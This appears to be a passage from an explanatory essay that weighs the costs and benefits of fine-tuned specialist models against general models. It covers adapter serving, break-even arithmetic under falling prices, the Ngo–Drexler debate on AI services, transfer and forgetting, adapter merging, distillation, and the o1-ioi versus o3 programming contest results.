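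Sharing a base model also saves storage. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) compares N complete models with one base model and N adapters. A thousand separate copies of a model with 7 billion weights would need 14 terabytes. A rank-8 adapter for four tables in each of the model's 32 layers takes up about 17 megabytes, so the base model and a thousand adapters would need about 31 gigabytes.

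*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only the ones it needs to the graphics processor. It predicts from the queue which adapters the next batch will need and fetches them while the current batch is running. The adapters share one pool of memory with the KV caches, which reduces the space lost to gaps. On one A100, a data-center processor, a 7-billion-weight model handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. With a separate full copy of the model for each specialist, the same processor handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 specialists and ran out of memory with 100.

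These tests used artificial traffic, but real traffic also seems to suit sharing. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, studied a week of requests at a large company with more than a thousand adapters in use. For one base model in one region, the five most popular adapters received over 70% of requests, and each of the others received far less than 1%. The popular adapters could justify their own processors, but the rest depend on sharing because each would leave a processor idle nearly all the time.

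Sharing can slow responses when the adapters differ in size, because the software often has to process the whole batch at the pace of its largest adapter. In one test, Jaiswal and colleagues mixed requests for a rank-8 adapter with requests for a rank-128 one, and the slowest 5% of the rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than they would have without the mixing. Placing adapters of similar size together and moving them as demand changed let them meet the same response-time targets with up to 50% fewer processors.

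Newer systems reduce the remaining overhead of serving many adapters. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used serving program, still slows down as requests spread over more adapters. With 128 adapters, LoRazor produced about 2.4 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second as vLLM by doing less work for each adapter. *Scute* (2026) covers adapter types even smaller than LoRA. One workstation graphics card held 1,024 of them at a few megabytes each. Converted to LoRA adapters of similar accuracy, they would have taken up 0.34 gigabytes each, or about 350 gigabytes in total.

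When specialists share a processor, one that needs a thousandth of it can cost about a thousandth of the rent. This largely solves the problem of idle hardware, provided that all the specialists use the same base model and customers allow their data on shared machines. But sharing does not reduce the build cost, F. An adapter that receives 0.1% of ten million queries a year answers 10,000 queries and, at $3.70 per thousand, saves $37 a year. At that rate, even a $300 build would take about eight years to repay.

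### Ten thousand diagnoses

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of low volume. Its system uses a medical model with 7 billion weights to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. The model extracts the facts, searches the medical literature, proposes a few diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and then chooses one. Each case costs $0.0072, compared with $0.0128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.0110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

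At 10,000 cases a year, the small model saves $56 compared with Gemini and $38 compared with Claude. (A caption in the paper gives the saving as $280 to $560, which contradicts the costs in the paper's table.) The saving over Gemini would take more than five years to repay a $300 build and 179 years to repay a $10,000 build. At $0.0035 per case, a DeepSeek model is cheaper than the small model, but it was much less accurate.

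Even the $56 saving depends on renting a processor at a low price and using it constantly. Bayeshi and colleagues say that each case uses 24,000 tokens and that an A100 processes 1.3 to 1.5 million tokens an hour, or roughly 58 cases. At $0.0072 per case, the processor must cost about $0.42 an hour. Above about $0.75 an hour, the specialist would cost more than Gemini. The 10,000 cases would also use only 2% of the processor's time over a year. A hospital that rented one all year at $0.42 an hour would spend about $3,700 to avoid a Gemini bill of $128.

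A hospital might still want the system because it was more accurate, diagnosing 60.1% of the test cases correctly against 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model alone diagnosed only 24.0% correctly, so the improvement came from the staged procedure and the literature search. The general models had neither, and might also have improved with them. The system was also slower, taking 24 seconds per case compared with 2.5 for the general models.

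The formula can include accuracy. If v is the value of one additional correct answer, and a_s and a_g are the shares of queries that the specialist and the general system get right, then

N = F / (c_g − c_s + v · (a_s − a_g))

If a correct diagnosis is worth one dollar more than a wrong one, the specialist's lead over Claude is worth 9.7 cents per case, about 25 times the saving in computing. Together, the two gains would repay a $10,000 build after about 99,000 cases. But if a specialist is one percentage point less accurate than the general system and each error costs a dollar, it loses $10 per thousand queries, which is more than Wang's specialist saves even at the uncached price.

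For the rheumatology clinic, computing costs are almost irrelevant. At the Chilean hospital's rate of about 7,700 referrals a year, a general model costing $4 per thousand would sort them all for $31 a year. The clinic might reasonably build a specialist to keep letters inside the hospital or to catch more of the urgent patients, but it could not justify one by the savings.

### When the general model gets cheaper

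So far, c_g has stayed the same. Suppose instead that it starts at c_0 and falls by a factor of D each year, while the specialist's cost stays at c_s. The specialist loses its advantage after

t* = ln(c_0 / c_s) / ln D

years. With V queries a year, the total saving up to that point is

V · [(c_0 − c_s) / ln D − c_s · t*]

Suppose again that the general system costs $4 per thousand queries and the specialist costs $0.30, but that the general system's price falls tenfold each year. It drops to $0.40 after one year, and the specialist's price advantage is gone after about 13 months. At a million queries a year, the specialist saves about $1,270 in total over that period. That is enough to recover a $300 build cost in about five weeks, but not a $10,000 build cost, which would require about 7.9 million queries a year.

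The actual rate of decline depends on what one measures. The most recent estimate from the research group Epoch AI, in Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the estimate compares the cheapest way of reaching a given score at different dates, on five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

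Others have found both faster and slower declines. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) estimates that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. An older Epoch AI estimate gave annual declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. It used prices per token, so it didn't account for newer models often using far more tokens to answer the same question.

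All of these figures may be too high for the work that specialists usually do. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Sorting letters or screening caregivers is probably closer to the lower end, where models were already cheap. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found a slower decline among cheap models, whose price per token halved every 1.1 years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A user may save more than this by switching to a smaller model, if one exists and becomes good enough.

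The next table applies these rates to the same example.

| Yearly fall in the general system's cost | Advantage lasts | Total saving at a million queries a year | Queries a year needed to repay $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lowest scores) | 59 months | $5,510 | 1.8 million |
| 1.9-fold (Du, cheap models) | 49 months | $4,640 | 2.2 million |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low estimate) | 19 months | $1,820 | 5.5 million |
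| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high estimate) | 13 months | $1,270 | 7.9 million |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 12 months | $1,140 | 8.8 million |
| 30-fold (CatalystNeuro) | 9 months | $860 | 11.6 million |

The break-even volume is therefore fairly uncertain, but at a million queries a year, a $10,000 build doesn't repay its cost under any of these rates. At constant prices, it would have done so in less than three years.

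The decline in cost may also slow. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that models below some minimum size will never be good general agents, however well developers train them. It also notes that small models trained by distillation tend to do better on benchmarks than in actual use, so benchmarks may overstate the fall in cost. People who always use the most capable model don't see a decline. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. A specialist that replaced such a model would save more each year, if it could keep matching the model's quality.

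### If specialists get cheaper too

Falling running costs do little to increase a specialist's total saving, because the general system it replaces is also getting cheaper. If both become ten times cheaper each year, the specialist keeps its percentage advantage, but the saving in dollars shrinks tenfold a year. At a million queries a year, the total saving would be about $1,610, however long the specialist stays in use. If the specialist's cost only halves each year while the general system's still falls tenfold, the advantage lasts 19 months and saves about $1,400. Even a specialist that cost nothing to run would save no more than V · c_0 / ln D, or $1,740, where V is the number of queries a year, c_0 is the general system's initial cost per query, and D is the factor by which that cost falls each year.

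A finished specialist would probably not get cheaper to run as fast as general models do. It benefits from cheaper processors and better serving software, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall in cost to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better training data and distillation. Much of that progress arrives in new models, so the owner has to rebuild the specialist on a newer base to benefit. Rebuilding should cost less than the first build because the labels and the test already exist.

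A lower build cost makes more difference. If agents could build an adequate specialist for $30, it would repay that cost after 8,100 queries at today's saving of $3.70 per thousand. But if the general system's price fell tenfold over the next year, the saving would shrink to $0.10 per thousand, and the same $30 build would need 300,000 queries. To keep the break-even volume at 8,100, the build cost would have to fall 37-fold in that year, to about 80 cents.

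Users save money from cheaper general models only after they switch to them and check that their prompts still work. A company that hasn't reviewed its choice of model for two years may be paying far more than necessary, and could wrongly conclude that it needs a specialist. Before building one, it should test the cheapest current general model on the same task.

### How long a tuned model lasts

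A specialist also has to stay available long enough to reach its break-even volume. Builders who fine-tune a company's private model can't take the weights elsewhere, so the company decides how long the specialist stays available. In 2025 OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

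OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's timetable, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a tuned model lost it on July 2. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't start new training jobs. Existing tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI shuts down the models they were made from. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is January 14, 2027, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

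This leaves little time to recover the cost of a new build. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, a user says that ordinary fine-tuning is available only for versions of GPT-4.1. A customer who fine-tuned one in the first days of January would have it for less than two weeks. At a million queries a year, even the $300 build in the falling-price example takes about five weeks to break even. The same user asks whether the money spent on tuned models will be wasted. Part of it will be for models that have not reached their break-even volume.

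An open-weight model avoids this risk because the builder can keep copies of the base model and the adapter and run them on any suitable hardware. Wang's specialist is based on Qwen3, so it can keep running after its teacher is shut down. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.4-nano on April 1, 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. If the home-care company stays with a general model, it will have to retest its prompt on the new one. If it has switched to the specialist by then, it can keep using the same model for as long as the task stays the same, but it will want to check the price of GPT-6 Luna before switching.

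## What is lost when tasks do not share one model?

Specialists trained from scratch lose the most, because each has to learn grammar, arithmetic and ordinary facts again. Specialists adapted from the same base model lose much less, since they start with most of that knowledge. They mainly fall short when a single query needs two kinds of skill, because fine-tuning a model on one task often damages its other abilities, and specialists working in a chain pass on only what each one writes down. However, a small model trained on several tasks at once can do worse at all of them than separate models of the same size.

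### Ngo's case for a single system

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that separate services would be less efficient than one system. His argument has three premises:

1. Many complex tasks don't divide into parts that separate systems could handle.
2. Even when they do, people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, each would have to acquire them separately.
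3. A system that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do doesn't need retraining for each one.

A single system that did everything would then be more efficient, and that is the kind of AGI Drexler thought nobody had a strong reason to build.

Ngo used his own essay to illustrate the first premise. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through reading and conversation, and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing. He accepted that a system could have parts, as a brain does, but objected to requiring that people choose the parts and understand what passes between them, because he expected training to find better divisions than engineers could.

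The third premise differs from Drexler's model, where each new system is separate and its first user has to wait. In Ngo's picture, the system that learns a task also performs it. General language models now do this to some extent. The 23 models that sorted Roberts's rheumatology letters took on the task after reading a paragraph of instructions.

This efficiency argument doesn't show that the single system would have goals of its own. One broad model could sort letters, translate and write code as separate, bounded services. Ngo also expects efficiency to push people out of decisions, but that claim needs a separate argument.

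### Drexler's reply

Drexler argued that distant skills have little in common. In correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized his report, he said he expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that it reflected the limits of human minds, though he said he didn't know how to argue for that. He also expected integrated systems to replace structured ones eventually.

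Where skills do overlap, Drexler proposed training a component once and using it everywhere. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, though this is common on playgrounds. A component that has learned how people behave in many settings could supply what the road data lacks. He called this kind of reuse "a powerful form of transfer learning". It is a good answer to the second premise, because a faculty that many services need has to be trained only once.

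Reusing a component works less well when the system calling it can't identify what to request. If a ball rolls into the road, a driving system has to consult a separate component for information about children before a child runs after it, so it must already treat the ball as a warning. In a single network, knowledge about children can affect the decision without a request. An engineer could have the driving system consult the component constantly, but would first have to anticipate the need.

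Drexler also thought the contrast between one model and many services was less sharp than it seemed. He cited a translation network from 2017 that contained thousands of small subnetworks, called experts. During training, it learned to send different fragments of a sentence to different experts, dividing the work within a single system. He told Shah that separate services could exchange vectors instead of text, and that developers could jointly train services that often worked together.

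This would answer much of Ngo's first objection, because training could then shape the boundaries between services. But Shah pointed out that the more closely services are integrated, the harder it is to tell what information each one has. Readable boundaries were one of the safety advantages of Drexler's model. Tightly joined services might have to become nearly as opaque as a single model to match its performance.

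### A thousand tasks on one base

When Drexler's report appeared, fine-tuning language models had been popular for only a few months. By 2023, Matthew Barnett could argue that a shared base model changes the calculation. Suppose that building a system for any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A thousand tasks then cost $1,000 trillion. Now suppose that $999 billion buys a base model with the abilities that all the tasks need, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For n tasks, the totals are:

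separate systems: n · C

shared base: G + n · a

Here C is the cost of building one system from scratch, G the cost of the base model, and a the cost of each adaptation. With Barnett's figures, a thousand tasks on a shared base cost $1.999 trillion, about one five-hundredth of the cost of separate systems. The two approaches cost the same for one task, and the shared base is cheaper for two or more.

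The figures are hypothetical, and they assume that tasks share 99.9% of their cost. If each adaptation cost $500 billion instead, the thousand tasks would cost about $501 trillion, and sharing would save only about half. The saving therefore depends on how much tasks have in common, which Ngo and Drexler disagreed about.

Barnett agreed with Ngo that many tasks draw on the same abilities and that training these repeatedly is wasteful. He also agreed with Drexler that customers may still receive many different systems. The base model can be part of the process that develops AI systems, where Drexler had always placed generality. But Barnett rejected the gradual picture he had taken from the services model, in which automation spreads from the cheapest tasks to automate to the most expensive. If most of the cost is common to all tasks, developers can automate very little before they have the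 base model and a great deal soon afterward.

He expected specialization to survive because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model, a company would shrink it as far as the task allowed. Translation might need only a small model, but a system doing a chief executive's job might benefit from being as general as possible, whatever it cost. This reason has weakened since 2023 because general models can now make short, routine decisions at little cost.

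### How far does learning carry over?

Hernandez and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what a shared base is worth in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They took models that had already trained on ordinary text, trained them further on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that learned Python from nothing. They expressed the advantage as the amount of additional Python that the second kind of model would need to catch up. When Python was scarce, this amount followed the formula

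D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_T is the additional data that the earlier training was worth, D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. A model ten times larger got about 2.4 times as much from its earlier training. Ten times as much Python raised D_T only about 1.5 times, so the advantage became less important as examples became plentiful. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result helps explain why a large base model can learn a task from relatively few labeled examples.

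More recent studies test whether training a model in one field improves it in another. Most use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and learns to produce more of the kinds of answers that earn a reward. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, programming and science benefited from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 4 billion weights. Training in any of four fields raised its mathematics score, but training in other fields hardly changed its logic and puzzle scores.

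The 2025 paper plausibly attributes this to the base model having already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Training in another field seems to draw out abilities the model already had. If so, most of the sharing took place during the original broad training, and these experiments measure only what a later stage adds.

Transfer can also run in only one direction. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), training in mathematics and programming improved each other but did not improve performance in fields that require a lot of specialized knowledge, while training in those fields improved both. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training made coding worse, though it raised the puzzle score from 9 to as much as 24.

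*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these contradictions. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other task.

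They attribute this to the strategies a model uses. On 240 questions from six benchmarks, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. Training on mathematics makes some strategies more common, including on other subjects. Performance on another task improves if those strategies suit it and declines if it needs strategies that have become rarer. The effect therefore depends on which strategies the base model already favored, as well as on the two subjects.

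Transfer between similar tasks is more reliable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a version of Kimi, an open Chinese model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks, four of which appeared after the training data had been collected. On one set of 20 projects that take several hours each, it completed 5, up from 1 before the training. But all six benchmarks involve programming, so the result provides little evidence about transfer to distant fields.

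Together, these studies support Ngo on tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning and Drexler on many others. A rheumatology clinic has little reason to expect that training its model on geometry would make it better at sorting letters, but teaching the model to read from scratch would be very wasteful.

### When sharing makes a small model worse

A model with few weights may not have room for several tasks. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tested this with *reward models*, which judge which of two answers is better and are often used to train other models. She trained separate specialists to judge conversation, reasoning and safety, and a single model on all three kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judged correctly.

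| System | Weights used per query | Total weights | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large specialists | 400 million | 1.2 billion | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One large model trained on everything | 400 million | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three small specialists | 150 million | 450 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The large specialists lead the single model by almost 11 points, but together they have three times as many weights. The small specialists are a fairer comparison, since their combined size is close to the single model's. They lead by less than 3 points, and the single model is slightly better on safety. So most of the large specialists' lead could be due to their larger total size.

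The smaller lead is still useful to a provider. A system of three small specialists is slightly more accurate than the single model and does less than half as much arithmetic per query, because each query goes to only one specialist. However, the system needs a way to choose the specialist for each query, since real users' questions don't come sorted into categories as the benchmark's did.

Some of the remaining lead may come from the training method. Pan tried many settings for each model, and the best reasoning specialists used DoRA, a variant of LoRA. With separate models, she could use DoRA for reasoning and another method for the other two tasks, while a single model has to use one method for all three. She did not test how much this contributed, although most of the small specialists' lead is in reasoning.

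The disadvantage of sharing may also shrink as models grow. A general reward model with 70 billion weights averaged 91.0 on the same benchmark and scored at least 89.7 in every category. This is consistent with the 400-million-weight model having done badly because it was small. The comparison is only suggestive, because the larger model had different training data and Pan's models were given both answers side by side, while the benchmark's usual procedure scores them separately.

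### What a specialist forgets

A specialist adapted from a shared base can still lose some of the base's abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of broader abilities when a model trains on a narrow task. It happens because many abilities depend on the same weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and nothing in those examples penalizes damage to other abilities.

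Mixing some of the original training data into the new examples reduces forgetting, but most developers keep that data private. It also helps to change the weights more slowly while the model is still making large errors, when training is most likely to do damage. If the new training is stored in an adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model, but forgetting can be just as severe while the adapter is in use.

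*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight were fine-tuned for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on a set of competition problems, but their score for following instructions about the form of an answer fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The programming models' score for answering questions in a conversation fell from 95.9% to 62.2%.

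Scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The nutrition models account for much of this, and without the two measures used for them, the average drop is about 24 points. One nutrition model estimated the carbohydrates in the message "Hello, world!"

This may not matter for a specialist that only sees its own task, such as a letter classifier that loses the ability to write poetry. The damage is more serious when the task turns out to need an ability that the training examples didn't exercise. One test required both a correct mathematical answer and a particular format, such as writing only in lowercase. The mathematics models got 65.0% of the answers right, compared with 40.6% for their parent models, but met the format requirements only 21.3% of the time, compared with 50.1%.

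### A question that crosses two fields

Suppose a man in Madrid has diabetes and needs to know how much carbohydrate he eats. He writes in Spanish that he had a slice of tortilla for lunch. In Spain, a tortilla is usually a potato omelette, but in Mexico and the United States the word normally means a flatbread.

A collection of narrow services might handle this in three steps. One service translates the message into English, a second estimates the carbohydrates, and a third translates the answer back. If the first service writes "a slice of tortilla", the second may calculate the carbohydrates for flatbread, because it doesn't receive the man's original wording or location, which could have shown what he meant. It then returns a number without specifying that the number is for flatbread, so the third service has no information it could use to warn him. The man may take the wrong dose of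 insulin even though each service did what it was asked to do.

It would help if the translator explained that the message came from Spain, or sent the original with its translation. But the translator has to recognize that the difference matters for nutrition, and the nutrition service needs information about what people eat in Spain. Each fix makes the services broader. This is close to Ngo's main complaint about the services model, that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single system.

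Tang and colleagues tested nutrition models on a similar task. They trained the models on meal descriptions in English, then gave them descriptions in other languages and asked for answers in the language of each description.

| System | Average error in nutrition estimates | Answers in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 85.6 | 77.3% |
| Nutrition specialist | 59.6 | 1.9% |
| Parent model, after reading the specialist's answer | 63.6 | 73.7% |

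The specialist made better estimates than its parent but almost never answered in the right language, so it had lost an ability the task needed. It was also far less accurate than it had been in English, where its average error was 16.4. The parent's error also more than doubled outside English, so some of the drop may be because the task is harder in other languages.

In the arrangement in the last row, the specialist answers first, and the parent then reads the original question and the specialist's answer and writes the final reply. This recovered most of both abilities without further training. The handoff between models added only about 4 points of error and lowered language consistency by about 4 percentage points. The method also worked with an unrelated general model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error on English meals fell from 17.4 to 14.1 when it could read the answers of a specialist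 with only 4 billion weights, lower than either model achieved alone.

This supports Drexler's claim that a system can call on a specialist instead of having the specialist's skill built in. But a general model combines the answers, and it can do so because it receives the whole question and can interpret both parts. The user also has to pay for two models and wait for both.

### Merging adapters

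If a provider has many specialists on one base model, it might try to combine their adapters into one. The simplest method is to average the corrections that the adapters make. For N adapters, the merged model uses

W + (1/N) · (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N)

where each BA is one adapter's correction to the base weights W. If the corrections have little in common, averaging weakens them all. With ten adapters, each correction has only a tenth of its original strength. Adding the corrections without dividing by N keeps each at full strength, but then every answer is also subject to nine irrelevant corrections.

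In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to do better with adapters that store documents. Hypernetworks such as Doc-to-LoRA convert a document into an internal representation and then into an adapter. Latent Merger combines the internal representations of several documents, and the hypernetwork turns the result into a single adapter. The researchers then asked the model questions about each document and scored how closely its wording matched the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

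| Method, using Doc-to-LoRA | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each document | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Averaged corrections, compressed to normal size | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Added corrections | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |

Latent Merger beat the other methods, but its score still fell by more than two-thirds with ten documents. The drop was smaller with another hypernetwork, SHINE, where the score fell from 56.8 to 30.2 with ten documents. These adapters store facts, and adapters that store skills might be easier or harder to merge. Pan also tried averaging the full weights of her specialists but couldn't get a model that did well in every category.

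For adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues found that the corrections for different passages were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.025 or less. But with millions of dimensions, even random directions score near zero, so low similarity between corrections is a poor guide to whether their subjects are related. The result is therefore weak support for Drexler's view that separate blocks of knowledge have little to do with each other.

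A provider often does not need to merge adapters. It can keep them separate and load the one each query needs, as existing serving software does for thousands of adapters. Merging is mainly useful when a query needs several adapters at once, but it performs poorly in those cases. On questions that required combining facts from two documents, the best merged adapter answered 42% correctly, compared with 36% for simple averaging.

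### Teaching one model what several specialists know

Distillation is a much better way to combine specialists, but it takes more work. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) started with a model of 35 billion weights and six specialists that their company, Kuaishou, had trained from it. The specialists covered areas such as following instructions, visual perception, general reasoning and business tasks.

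The researchers first averaged the weights of all seven models to get a starting point for the new model. The new model then wrote its own answers to questions from each area, and the specialist in that area supplied the soft targets for every token, so the specialists corrected mistakes the new model actually made. The researchers chose questions that a specialist could answer and the original model couldn't, gave each specialist equal influence, and used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit forgetting.

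The specialists averaged 73.67 in their own areas, compared with 70.10 for the original model. The combined model averaged 73.57, recovering 97% of the gain, and did better than the perception specialist at perception. The best method of merging weights without further training recovered only 42%. Most of the tests are private to the company, but the method used to make the combined model did about as well on public tests in a second experiment, with a model of 4 billion weights.

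The result also limits what one can conclude from Pan's experiment. The combined model has nearly all the skills of the six specialists with a sixth of their total weights, since it is the same size as each of them. It has far more capacity than Pan's model, and it started from a base that was already good at all six areas. It also uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, routing each token among internal experts much as the translation network that Drexler cited did.

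Another experiment suggests that a combined model can do much better than its teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a model taught by four specialists averaged 58.8 on their tasks, 14 points more than the specialists. It also scored 11 points higher than a model trained on the four tasks together without specialist teachers. But the method is meant for students more capable than their teachers, so much of the lead over the specialists may come from the student's own ability.

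Large developers increasingly make general models this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion weights that learned from twelve specialists in areas including mathematics, programming, search and safety. Its developers considered the specialists too unbalanced to release on their own. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) similarly describes five specialists in tasks that involve images. Each was the best in its own area and weaker elsewhere. The two strongest overall had trained on several areas before specializing.

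Drexler expected a general process to produce specialized products, whereas these projects build specialists as a stage in producing a general model. This gives the general model much of the benefit of separate training, but a developer must build all the specialists and then run another round of training to combine them. A company that releases a new general model every few months can include that round in its schedule. A service that builds a specialist whenever someone asks would have to repeat the round for each new request, or leave the newest specialists outside the shared model until the next one.

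## Do specialists stay ahead as general models improve?

A specialist that works with text, mathematics or code usually loses its lead to a newer general model, sometimes within months. Its builder can regain some of that lead by repeating the work on a newer base model, which already includes the general improvements. Specialists have stayed ahead longer in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where the input isn't text and a small, fast program suits the work.

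### Shah's prediction

Rohin Shah, who doubted Drexler's view that distant skills have little in common, compared *integrated* systems, which are single networks trained from input to output, with *structured* systems, whose parts engineers design and connect. He expected an integrated system to do better on any particular task once developers had enough data, computing power and model size, and a structured system to do better until then. Harder tasks need more of all three, so at any given time structured systems should be doing the hardest tasks that machines can do at all. Integrated systems would then take over those tasks, while engineers built new structured systems for harder ones.

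Shah thought this would continue until AI was slightly past human level, and he made no prediction beyond that. He also limited the claim to inputs similar to the training data, because he expected structured systems to perform better on unfamiliar ones.

An integrated system can still be narrow. The DOOM controller described earlier is one network trained from input to output, and it only plays DOOM. Shah separately expected that a single general agent would beat a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build one. A narrow network that stays ahead of every general model would be evidence against that expectation, but not against the prediction about structure.

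The prediction about structure gains support when a single model without hand-designed structure beats a hand-designed system that had led on a hard task. A structured system that kept its lead for many years over integrated models with plenty of data and computing power would be evidence against it.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg trained on financial and general text, was probably never ahead of GPT-4, though commentators often cite it as a specialist that a general model overtook. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model was the best of the compared models with tens of billions of weights, and that it sometimes matched models several times larger. Those comparisons did not include GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before the paper appeared. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers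 for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the tasks the two had in common, though not at picking out the names of people and companies.

Med-PaLM 2 is a better example. Google made it in 2023 by fine-tuning its general PaLM model for medicine, and it scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. That November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a procedure for getting better answers from GPT-4 without fine-tuning it for medicine. For each question, Medprompt finds similar practice questions, shows GPT-4 its own worked solutions to them, has it answer several times with the options in different orders, and takes the most common answer. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA.

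This is good evidence that the medical fine-tuning was unnecessary. It is weaker evidence for Shah, because Medprompt is itself a structure that people designed around the model. About a year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did better with an ordinary prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt.

### Contest strategies that a model learned for itself

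OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the most detailed case, comparing a specialist with the general models released before and after it. The specialist, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students. To create it, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on difficult programming problems and built an elaborate procedure for choosing which answers to submit.

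The procedure divided each problem into the parts that the judges score separately and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The model also wrote random test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned score and test results, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

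The next general model, o3, had no such procedure. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 candidate solutions, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (gold: about 360 of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
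| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

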